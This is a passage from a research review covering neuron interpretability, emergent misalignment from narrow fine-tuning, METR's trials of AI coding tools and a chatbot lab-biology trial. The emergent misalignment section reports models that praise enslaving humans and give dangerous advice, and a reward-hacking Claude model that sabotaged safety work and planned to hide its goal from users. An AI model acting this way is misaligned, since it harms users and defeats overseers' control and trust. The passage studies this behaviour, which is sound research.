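AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely resembles a neuron's topic, and a latent that responds to a single token in a random network might also pass. In a test more informative about the model, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, so the descriptions captured much of what the neuron contributed to the model.

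inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity result came from one model. This group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Within each family of ordinary models (without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
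|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The result for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left a shared expert that processes every token untouched. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

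These counts make explaining a large model completely look laborious, since 286,000 neurons per token are too many to read even when each one is readable. They don't show that any neuron mixes unrelated concepts. inneratom-ai's other finding is more relevant to that question. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When a simple clustering method grouped the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself. It also plans a labelling study of the 90% estimate.

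Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where models need compression much more, but not in the MLP neurons, because packing concepts together everywhere would create too much interference. This could reconcile some of the evidence, since Heap and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream and the 2026 studies examined MLP neurons. If so, a tool for the residual stream could still be necessary even if neurons are readable.

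Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can be used to trace how a model reaches an answer as sparsely as autoencoder latents can, with circuits of about a hundred neurons. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them also avoids training an autoencoder, which is an approximation.

Results could still differ on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a critic writing as testingthewaters pointed out that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, and asked for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. The critic also proposed testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a very simple baseline, just reading the prompt.

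In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the texts that activated them and the concepts they contributed, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

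## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour broadly

The auditor in Shone and Dunlap's test was looking for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that nobody planned.

Developers often fine-tune a language model on one kind of task, such as writing code, and expect its other behaviour to change little. Researchers already knew of exceptions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless. This was still very different from a model learning to write bad code and then expressing admiration for Nazis.

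Betley, Tan and colleagues described such a model in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend. The team used the term emergent misalignment for misaligned behaviour that spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated questions.

### An accidental discovery

The team found the effect while studying whether models can describe behaviours they learned in fine-tuning. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, to write insecure code. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No", so they asked it about other subjects.

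The training set had 6,000 examples. In each one, someone who seems to be a beginner asks for simple Python code, and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. The team removed comments from the code and searched for words that would reveal the flaws.

They then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, many times each. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. Other answers gave users dangerous advice. GPT-4o also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

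By this measure, 20% of the answers were misaligned. On 48 further questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7%, so the eight questions brought out the effect unusually well. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee pointed out that every other model gave misaligned answers to the 48 questions about 3% of the time or less. The authors replied with results for a newer model, GPT-4.1, which had much higher rates than GPT-4o.

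### Secure code and requested flaws

Two controls show that the effect depends on what the training examples contain. In the first, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on similar requests answered with secure code, and the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so training on code is not enough to cause the effect.

The second control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for a flaw, for example to use in a computer security class. The misalignment almost disappeared. Since the answers were the same, the code's flaws and vocabulary can't explain the effect on their own. It seems to matter that the model gives flawed code to someone who didn't ask for flaws and may not notice them.

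Betley and colleagues took this to mean that the training data must imply malicious intent. The referee objected that mentioning a class might instead prevent the behaviour from spreading by giving the model a strong harmless context. Both accounts predict the same result, so the control doesn't show which is right. Domingues and colleagues also cite later work in which models passed the standard tests but became misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. Good answers to ordinary questions therefore don't prove that fine-tuning left a model unaffected.

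A third comparison used a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Evans, a member of the team, explained in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment* that, unlike this model, the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The contrast is clear on the eight questions and on several benchmarks, but not on the 48 questions fixed in advance, where the jailbroken model's rate was 5.2%.

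### A survey of what researchers expected

Before publication, the team gave researchers a list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with others, and the researchers did not know which were real. Evans recalled in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*) that people in "this little survey" did not expect the result.

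The mixed list matters because few people would ask about a single strange result if it had not happened, so the question gives the answer away. People who know the answer are prone to hindsight bias. With a mixed list, respondents have to judge each result without being told whether it is real. Their ratings of the other results also show whether they found this one especially surprising or would call almost anything surprising. This works only if the invented results are about as odd and specific as the real ones.

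Evans did not give the number of respondents or the exact wording in the interview. If ten researchers took part and none expected the result, as many as 26% of similar researchers might still have predicted it (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 30 respondents, the limit would be about 10%. The wording matters because calling a result surprising is different from giving it a low probability. The survey is reasonable evidence that the people asked did not expect the result, but it can't measure how confidently the whole field held the belief.

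Opinions formed after publication are even weaker evidence. One of *Nature*'s referees called the result "very surprising". The other initially found it original, but argued in the second round of review that it was not surprising, because earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. The authors replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, while their model misbehaved on harmless ones. Their reply answers the argument, but neither referee's opinion shows what that referee would have predicted beforehand.

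### Other models and datasets

Other groups soon produced the effect with different data. According to the authors' replies in the *Peer Review File*, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and more than 95% were coherent. They found the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The replies also give rates from another group, Chua and colleagues:

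| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Bad legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Bad security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | not given | 48% |

These replications trained models on bad advice, whereas the original experiment used code. The test questions often invite advice, so they are closer to the replications' training data, and the higher rates are not simply a stronger version of the first result. Still, a model that learns to recommend the wrong medicine and then gives harmful answers on other subjects has generalised well beyond its training data.

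The effect of training on number sequences is harder to explain by similarity. Betley and colleagues told a model to be malicious, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained GPT-4o on the lists without that instruction. The lists contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the questions were formatted like the training data. The effect was absent when the lists came from a model given a harmless instruction or none.

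More recent work has used more questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on medical, financial and sports data with 168 prompts outside those subjects, and found misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. By contrast, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared each of 12 open models with its own starting point and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

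The effect also requires a fairly large share of harmful data. The *Peer Review File* cites a study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI in which at least 75% of the examples had to be bad when the training data was code, and at least 25% when it was medical advice. A developer who accidentally includes a few bad examples in a large dataset is probably at much less risk than the original experiment might suggest.

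### Models that learn to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, so a team at Anthropic tried something closer to normal practice, which Evans described to 80,000 Hours. The team used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model to write code, scoring each completed task. Some tasks had a loophole that allowed reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work.

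As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. In its written reasoning, it sometimes planned to hide from users that its goal was to get as much reward as possible.

In this experiment, the model found the cheating itself rather than learning it from a dataset designed to be harmful. But the researchers included tasks that allowed cheating, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Wang and colleagues got a different result, according to the *Peer Review File*. They found that fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

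Evans gave another case, which arose by accident. Anthropic had trained some models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure their capabilities. These models turned out to be somewhat misaligned.

### Why the reported rates vary

The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked it to answer as Python code. The format mattered even more in a base model fine-tuned on insecure code. When the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", 58.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when the labels were "User_1" and "User_2". After training on secure code, the corresponding rates were 2.6% and 1.6%, so insecure code raised the rate in both formats, but by much more in the first.

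The scoring adds more uncertainty. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored existing model answers, varying the judge model and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticized judge prompts that say "I am worried it might be harmful", since this wording may influence the verdict.

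Some answers that the judge labels misaligned may result from damage to the model. Fine-tuning on unusual data can erode general abilities or earlier safety training without giving the model any new malicious tendency. To see how large this effect might be, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one of unpopular aesthetic preferences and one about excrement. Among coherent answers, 5.9% were judged misaligned after training on the first dataset and 4.5% after training on the second. A rate of about 5% after harmful training could therefore be mostly an effect of strange data, although the baseline might be different for another model or judge. Rates of 30 or 40% are much too high for this explanation.

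Betley and colleagues told the referees that the exact size of the effect was not very important because they aimed to show that it exists. That is a fair reply for the first paper, but anyone who wants to compare models or test a way of preventing the effect needs to be able to tell 4% from 13%.

Unmatched data can also mislead researchers about how well realignment works. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. Forty good examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

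### EMERGE

Domingues and colleagues introduced EMERGE, a benchmark designed to deal with these problems. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, most of them from earlier work on emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control with the same seed, settings and prompts but harmless answers.

The benchmark has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers followed *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) in counting only behaviour outside the subject of the training data, so they removed test items on that subject. Two judge models from different companies scored the answers,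 and separate tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following checked for lost capability.

If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the reported shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. For four of the behaviours, Domingues and colleagues compared harmful fine-tuning with matched controls that had similar changes in capability.

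| Behaviour | Average shift, harmful answers | Average shift, matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |

This is strong evidence that the harmful answers cause the change, since the controls were trained on the same prompts. Lost capability can't explain most of the change.

The figure for deception needs more caution. Many of these items pressure a model to deny something it has been told is true, and the original models already gave deceptive answers to 46 to 70% of them. The formula gives the same increase more weight when the starting rate is high, so a rise from 60% to 77% counts as a shift of 0.43, while a rise from 5% to 22% counts as 0.18. Deception is also hard to judge. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two judges scored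 only 0.44 and 0.36 against one person's labels, compared with about 0.6 on average across all behaviours. These estimates are based on about 22 answers per behaviour.

The average shift across behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.2 for four other models, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on the capability tests, so part of its large shift may reflect damage to the model.

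At the other end, Gemma-4-31B had a shift of 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. These newer models may have learned little from the fine-tuning, rather than being resistant to emergent misalignment. In a check with only 23 questions, six of the models hallucinated much more on new subjects after training on a dataset of hallucinated answers, with shifts between 0.48 and 1.00. The shifts for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B were 0.01 and 0.00. If a model hasn't picked up the trained habit, testing it can't establish whether the habit would spread. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, reaches too little of Qwen3.8's unusual design.

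EMERGE did not reproduce the original headline result either. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. This fits Evans's observation that training on insecure code produces the effect less reliably in weaker models than in GPT-4o. The insecure-code dataset was the only one without a matched control.

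The eight questions are still a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed overall, but a poor guide to which behaviours have changed. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rates on these questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. But when two models had identical rates, the behaviour that differed most between them typically differed by 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce.

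EMERGE trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that repeated training on the same data produces varying amounts of misalignment. The order of models with similar scores could therefore change in a rerun. The evidence for the effect no longer depends on any single run, because several groups have produced it with different models, datasets and judges, and it is absent or much weaker in the controls. Its size depends on the model, the training data and how researchers measure it.

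### Possible causes

Evans's tentative explanation is that each training example makes the assistant character the model plays slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to slip a flaw into a beginner's code. Being malicious only when writing code would be enough to fit the training data, but nothing in the data discourages the broader change. Evans also suggests that a generally bad assistant may be easier to learn, because one that is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would be unlike the characters in the text the model learned from.

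The base-model result fits this account, since misalignment was ten times as common when the prompt cast the model as an assistant. Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside GPT-4o that fits it. They used sparse autoencoders to identify a "toxic persona" feature, and they could raise or lower misalignment by changing the feature's strength. This is better evidence than a plausible label for the feature, because it tests what the feature does. But it doesn't explain why training on a narrow task strengthens the feature.

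Researchers have ruled out the early idea that the effect depends on a model's prior safety training, because it also appears in base models and in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

Researchers still disagree about when misalignment appears during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so stopping early usually avoids the problem and keeps more than 90% of the gain on the task. Evans reported that insecure code and misaligned answers became more likely together, and that the difference from the secure-code control was visible very early. Turner and colleagues had described a sudden change of direction in the weights as a sign of the transition to misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that this change did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour.

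Domingues and colleagues point out that each competing explanation rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. A fair test would require training the same models on the same data, with several seeds for each, and measuring them in the same way.

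## Whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers

By early 2025, programmers had widely adopted AI coding tools, and it seemed obvious that the tools made them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier experiments that supported this view. Peng and colleagues had found a 56% speedup on a coding task, and Paradis and colleagues had found a 21% speedup. But Peng's task was to write a very basic web server that passed automatic tests the programmers could see. Most software work is very different, and the language models' training data probably included many such servers.

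Other studies looked at real work but measured output. Cui and colleagues, for example, found that AI increased the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase, which another developer usually reviews) by 26%. AI can raise such counts without getting more done, for example if programmers split the same work into smaller pull requests or AI writes longer code that does the same thing.

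### METR's trial

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. If it was not, they had to avoid all generative AI. They recorded their screens, reported the time each task took and earned $150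 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, AI could not influence which tasks they chose or how they divided them up, but it could still affect how much code they wrote. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected the task to take without it. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.16), but researchers who measured productivity in lines of code could have reported it as a large gain.

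To estimate the effect on time, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and ε is the variation left over. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

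Including F removes much of the variation caused by differences in task size, and the coin flip can't have affected F because the forecast came first. Without this adjustment, the tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, partly because they happened to be slightly harder. On average, they were forecast to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks.

### Forecasts and the result

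METR also described the study to experts in economics and machine learning and offered them money for accurate predictions of the result.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, before each task | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured times | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

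These recorded forecasts are much better evidence of what people considered obvious than the informal survey about emergent misalignment. They are numerical, come from people with different backgrounds, and refer to the exact quantity the trial measured.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But they were wrong about the difference that AI made. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so even after dozens of hours they had nothing to compare directly.

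The developers' misjudgement may also help explain the slowdown. Those who were allowed to use AI didn't have to, so anyone who knew when it would waste time should have lost almost no time by having the option. Some may have knowingly accepted slower work because it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, but that doesn't explain why they thought they had saved time.

The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. The interval begins just above zero, and it widens somewhat if the calculation treats the 16 developers, as well as their tasks, as a random sample. But even if AI made the tasks take only 2% longer, the developers' estimate that it cut their time by 20% would be badly wrong. METR later said it had considered presenting the trial mainly as evidence that people are bad at estimating the speedup from AI, because that conclusion was more robust. It kept the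 slowdown in the headline because it was confident in the measurement and did not want to choose what readers saw based on its own views about AI.

One trial also can't show how much the effect would differ with other developers and projects. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that the effect varies between studies about as much as effects do in collections of medical and economic trials. Under one such assumption, the average effect of the same generation of tools could plausibly be between 55% less time and 193% more. The probability that the average was a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. With a single study, the width of that range depends largely on the assumption. But assuming no variation, as readers do when they apply the 19% to programmers in general, is harder to defend.

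### The search for a cause

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, subsets of the tasks and 143 hours of screen recordings that they labelled by hand. They found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best.
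- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and often had to clean up the code they accepted.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd line of code had to stay.

The evidence against six other factors mostly rules out mistakes in the experiment. Times from the screen recordings gave nearly the same slowdown as the developers' own reports (25% and 24% on the same tasks). Few developers broke the rules, and developers used AI on most tasks where it was allowed. Unfinished tasks, an unfamiliar editor, outdated models and the choice of statistical method also do not explain the slowdown.

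The evidence was mixed or missing for the remaining ten factors, including skill with AI tools. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one developer who had used it for longer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then corrected a mistake in their survey response, reporting that they had also had more than 100 hours of experience. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours of experience to roughly zero.

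That reversal is a good reason to treat the whole list as hypotheses, as Becker and colleagues do. The trial was too small to test so many subgroups reliably, and it included no small projects, so the evidence on project size comes mainly from developers' comments and comparisons with other studies. Still, the five supported factors would explain why experiments on short, unfamiliar tasks found speedups. The trial and those experiments are consistent if AI helps most when a programmer is starting something new.

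### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, including some in smaller and younger projects.

| Trial and group | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
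|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

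A trial can understate the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long by hand. AI saves 60% of the time on 40 of them and 10% on the other 60, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the last 60, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. Randomly assigning which tasks allow AI still makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work. Collecting more of them would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

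If developers abandon the hardest tasks that the coin flip assigns them to do by hand, the tasks they finish by hand will be easier than the ones they finish with AI, and AI will look slower than it is. In the first trial, developers who failed to meet their commitments left seven tasks undone without AI and six with it. In the second, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

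METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup. This assumes that developers know where AI helps most, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checked this assumption with METR's data. AI saved about 6% of the time across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, although TFD gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference. A rough adjustment for the missing developers and tasks, with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, raised the overall saving to 20%, but the true figure can't be calculated without data on the tasks that developers never submitted.

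The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described keeping tasks out of the trial that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, along with large, open-ended ones. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown applies to a narrower set of tasks than it appeared, and AI may have done better across all the developers' work.

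### Measurements from 2026

The 2025 slowdown does not apply to current tools. Developers in the first trial mostly used an editor with a chat window and an early agent, and the models have improved greatly since. But nobody has successfully repeated the trial with the new tools, so it is unknown how much they speed up experienced developers working on their own projects.

One way to avoid refusals is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants also couldn't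 hold back tasks that suited AI best. But the figure measures the gain from one model to another on a single, easily scored task, not the advantage over working without AI.

Other estimates are based on how much code programmers produce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The 2025 trial was designed to avoid measures like lines of code, and developers in that trial wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this with the middle of that range reduces Kwa's estimate to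 about 2.

AI tools speed up coding more than they speed up the rest of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the amount of finished software rose less. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), results from other field studies range from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests, and some studies found large early gains that faded within months. The studies also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across studies, while a typical study used only five.

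### What programmers' own estimates are worth

When researchers can't recruit people willing to work without AI for a trial, the easiest alternative is to ask workers how much it helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one.

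METR has doubts about even the lower figures. Its staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic.

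The gap between perceived and measured speed is the more durable finding of the 2025 trial, because it concerns how people judge their own work rather than what a particular model could do. But it comes from only 16 developers. METR knows of no other study that compared self-reports with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure, and the second trial can't settle the matter because its measured times are unreliable. Today's programmers may be right that AI makes them much faster, but their estimates are weak evidence of how much. Subtracting the 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points wouldn't correct those estimates, because nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same.

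## Whether chatbots help novices do laboratory biology

By 2025, chatbots were outscoring experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models scored up to 60% above PhD-level biologists on open-ended questions. These results seemed to imply that a chatbot would clearly help a beginner with laboratory work. Such help would matter for safety because the difficulty of the work partly holds back untrained people who might want to make a dangerous virus.

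Not everyone accepted the inference. Biologists disagree about how much of their work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares written tests to a driver's manual, which someone can memorize without being able to drive.

### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and worked in a laboratory four hours a day for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so as a group they lacked practice more than knowledge.

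Everyone first had four hours of training in using chatbots. The study then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots blocked. Both groups received goals, equipment and materials but no instructions. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. These stand in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

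The team preregistered completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) finished, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if chatbots made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

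### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Some were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts.

| Source | People | Would finish without chatbots | Would finish with chatbots |
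|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

As with the trial of experienced programmers, these forecasts are good evidence that people held the belief before the test. Active Site's own team expected even more. It chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% would finish without chatbots and 40.4% with them.

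Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, with the biosecurity experts in between. But the groups were small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly redrew the sample at random, they got the same order in more than 75% of the draws, so the ranking is likely but not certain.

The forecasters had also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so the trial may not have caused all of that.

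A modest change seems reasonable, since the trial tested one group of people on one part of what an attack would require. The forecasters did think a different result would matter. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with chatbots finished and 5% of those without did, they gave a median risk of 0.7%.

### A result that depends on nine people

Only nine people finished, so the comparison is very imprecise. The completion rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Chatbots might have more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing or cut it to about a quarter.

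With the completion rates the team expected, a trial of about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference between groups. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and few people finished them. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

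A few able people also strongly influenced the result. In the internet-only group, 18% succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about 2% would have managed both, but at least 6.6% did. The same people evidently tended to succeed at everything, and the main result depended partly on which group they happened to join. If two more people in the chatbot group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

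The trial is much more informative about large effects. If each novice with a chatbot had a 27% chance of finishing, as the forecasters' median implied, the probability that four or fewer out of 77 would finish would be about one in a million. Even with the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.4%. The forecasts also implied that chatbots would raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points, but the data are compatible with effects ranging from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 7.

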